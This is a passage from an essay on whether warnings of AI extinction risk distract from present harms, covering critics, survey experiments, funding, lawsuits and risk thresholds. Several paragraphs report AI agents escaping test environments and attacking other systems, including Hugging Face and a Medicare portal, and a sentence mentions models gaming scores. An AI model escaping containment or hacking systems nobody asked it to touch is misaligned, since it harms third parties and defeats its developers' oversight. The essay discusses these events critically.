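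Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whether or not tech executives believe their warnings of catastrophe, the warnings are "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI is already known to do. She finds the timing suspicious because Americans of different parties were uniting against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. But Coxon's resignation had just made extinction the main news about AI, which explains the timing at least as well.

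Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of talk about catastrophe has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself highly dangerous. He still defends Coxon against personal attacks and thinks that many people at the companies sincerely believe the warnings. Richard Seymour is less charitable in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He reads the warnings as a claim by insiders that their own work is "maximally important" and deserves unprecedented investment.

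Many journalists wrote that the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, prefers the explanation of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On her account, the company's poor security was to blame, and talk of a rogue machine shifts responsibility away from the company.

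Ball and Mitchell are right that OpenAI was responsible. But the missing safeguards explain only how the agents could get out. People who fear a loss of control are worried about why the agents attacked another company's platform when nobody had asked them to, and that question remains even if OpenAI takes all the blame.

In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the real counter-argument is about "the framing" rather than the probabilities. Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that interviewers assume whoever builds a technology knows best what it will do to the world. The criticism of interviewers is fair, because an engineer who knows a great deal about how a model behaves in tests may know very little about how governments would respond to an attack.

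The psychologist Steven Pinker worries that talk of doom may backfire. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he accepts that AI is dangerous but calls most extinction scenarios "preposterous". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. If he is right, talk of doom could crowd out ordinary safety work as well as work on bias or fraud. After an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, Korman, for example, argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the real danger was mundane and that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making it worse.

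Scott Alexander, the blogger to whom Pinker addressed his letter, replies to the more cynical critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he resigned. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) adds that industry insiders have been promoting attacks on people who warn about AI. They would have little reason to do so if the warnings were good for business, though warnings that help one company may not help another.

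This is a good answer to Gebru and Seymour, who question the motives behind the warnings. It doesn't answer Lennard or Ball, because a sincere warning can distract people just as well as a cynical one. Someone has to measure the warnings' effects to find out whether they do distract people.

### Effects on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing convenient ones after seeing the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

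Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

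Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI was capable of causing. They realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The number in brackets is a p-value, which measures how easily chance could have produced the result. Researchers usually treat a result as significant if the p-value is below 0.05. These p-values include a correction because there were 69 hypotheses. Without it, chance alone would make three or four look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

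| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
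| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they also distracted people from immediate harm, the last four rows should show falls, but only one does. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter slightly less if they happened, but the fall is only about a twentieth of the scale and just short of statistical significance.

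That result deserves attention, since losing a job may well seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the same headlines also seemed to make immediate harms look more likely, and the fall in perceived seriousness did not reappear in the larger third study. Any distraction was probably small and inconsistent.

In the third study, all four groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd, since extinction would be a far greater loss than an immediate harm such as unemployment. A ten-point scale may be a bad way to compare losses of such different sizes.

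The experiments have other limits. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics worry about years of news coverage. Participants also rated each harm separately, so nobody had to give up concern about one to express concern about another. And the control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction takes space from another story.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one had to pick the most and least compelling of four messages.

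Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes. Messages about inequality and mental health also did badly, worse than those about weapons of mass destruction, so people didn't simply prefer messages about present harms to those about catastrophic ones.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand safeguards against it, but they recommend talking about jobs and children instead. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract people from present harms. But the test measured what persuades people rather than what they click on, and it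 took place almost a year before Hubinger's post.

### Effects on money and research

None of this shows whether talk of extinction diverts money or changes laws. A foundation's trustees decide what it funds and a few hundred legislators decide what a parliament debates, and their choices can change while public opinion stays the same. Testing these claims would require records of grants, research and legislation, and an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

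Marcus thinks that people who warn of doom have raised perhaps a billion dollars in total. That is about 4 per cent of the $25.2 billion that Swoboda and colleagues give for investment in generative AI in a single year, so the warnings have not taken much money away from building AI. But charities that study biased algorithms have far smaller budgets, and a billion dollars would make an enormous difference to them. Whether the warnings have taken money from these charities depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded, which might have been research on bias for some and malaria nets for others.

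Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. This rules out a collapse in their funding, but they might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Marcus also claims that whenever people say AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". Investment and warnings have grown together, but that would also happen if impressive products caused both, as Swoboda and colleagues argue. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Share prices fall for many reasons, so one bad week proves little, but if the warnings worked as a sales pitch, shares should have risen.

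Some research addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks. A method for detecting when a model says whatever will earn it a high score could help expose both a dangerous superintelligence and a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable teenager. And if Kasirzadeh is right that many smaller disruptions could add up to an irreversible collapse, work on misinformation is partly work on existential risk.

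### Effects on lawmaking

According to the version of the distraction argument that concerns lawmaking, technology companies use the fear of extinction to take charge of their own regulation. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers this a more immediate danger than AI itself.

American authorities are still acting on present harms. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. A month later California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result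 of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has combined the two concerns in one inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for documents on privacy policies as well as on safety incidents and safeguards. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

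Harm done by an escaped agent is relevant to both sides of the argument. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm with a real victim. It was also the kind of event that people who fear extinction had predicted, because a system acted against its developers' wishes and they failed to stop it in time. A regulator can investigate the attack without deciding which kind of harm it was.

However, these cases mostly involve enforcing existing laws. The critics also worry that talk of extinction will crowd out new laws on present harms, and a lawsuit by an attorney general takes up none of a legislature's time. Newsom's decisions in 2024 are better evidence, because California's legislature sent him bills on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk. He signed the deepfake bills and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. If talk of extinction were crowding out laws on present harms, one would expect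 the opposite.

Stoller's worry about who writes the rules still applies. A law against catastrophic risk could require tests that only the largest companies can afford, which would protect them from competitors. But the same could happen with a law on privacy or bias, so lobbying deserves scrutiny whatever the law's subject.

### How likely a catastrophe must be to deserve attention

Talk of extinction could be justified even if it takes some attention away from present harms, provided the danger is serious enough. The philosopher Huw Price thinks the editors of *Nature* overlooked a basic safety principle, which he sums up as "big bang, low bar". It means that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously.

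Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

AI could put eight billion people at risk. Price suggests that the risk people accept from a technology that might kill everyone should be, very roughly, no higher than that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. So anyone who wants to set the danger aside has to be extremely confident that it is tiny.

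This weakens the common complaint that nobody can justify such estimates. Ball says that Hubinger's 10 per cent seems "plucked out of thin air", and Pinker, quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), describes Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points". Ball and Pinker may well be right, but the true chance could be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times lower than Hubinger thinks, and still be a thousand times higher than Price's limit.

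If a big enough disaster deserves attention however unlikely it is, anyone can demand attention by inventing a bigger one. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to give you an astronomical reward tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if you decide only by multiplying the reward by its tiny probability, you should hand over the wallet.

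Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry. He answers that people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This distinguishes AI risk from the mugger case, but it makes his argument depend on expert opinion after all. The argument would be much weaker if Ball were right that the experts have no special insight into this question.

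The principle also shows only that a risk deserves some attention. It doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget between preventing extinction and preventing fraud. Present harms meet any threshold for attention because they are already happening. Price wants the same community to work on both present harms and extinction risks, and calls the recent polarisation "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

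### Distraction by promises of rescue

Promises that AI will soon solve everything can also distract from present harms. Ball mentions Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and says that the British government under Keir Starmer seemed "totally in thrall" to hype about the economy. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, accuses the industry of using fantasies of technological dominance to hide its financial weaknesses and fend off regulation. Lennard sees the promises and the threats as parts of one story with religious overtones, in which humanity approaches a threshold that leads to either destruction or salvation.

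But the distraction argument is more convincing against hopeful talk of a singularity than against warnings of catastrophe. An official who believes that AI might kill everyone has a reason to inspect the companies and slow them down, and the inspectors may also find ordinary security failures. An official who believes that AI will soon cure every disease has a reason to leave the companies alone, because people would die during each month of delay. Polluted water near a data centre may then seem minor by comparison.

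This point concerns what the two beliefs justify, and nobody has shown how much either belief affects real decisions. Talk of a singularity also doesn't always make present harms look unimportant. For example, Clark announced that the singularity had begun and asked for safeguards in the same lecture.

Expecting a future technology to solve a problem becomes dangerous when people neglect the problem as a result. If a government had stopped preparing for pandemics because it trusted Kurzweil's forecast of virus-fighting nanobots, it would have faced COVID-19 without nanobots or masks.
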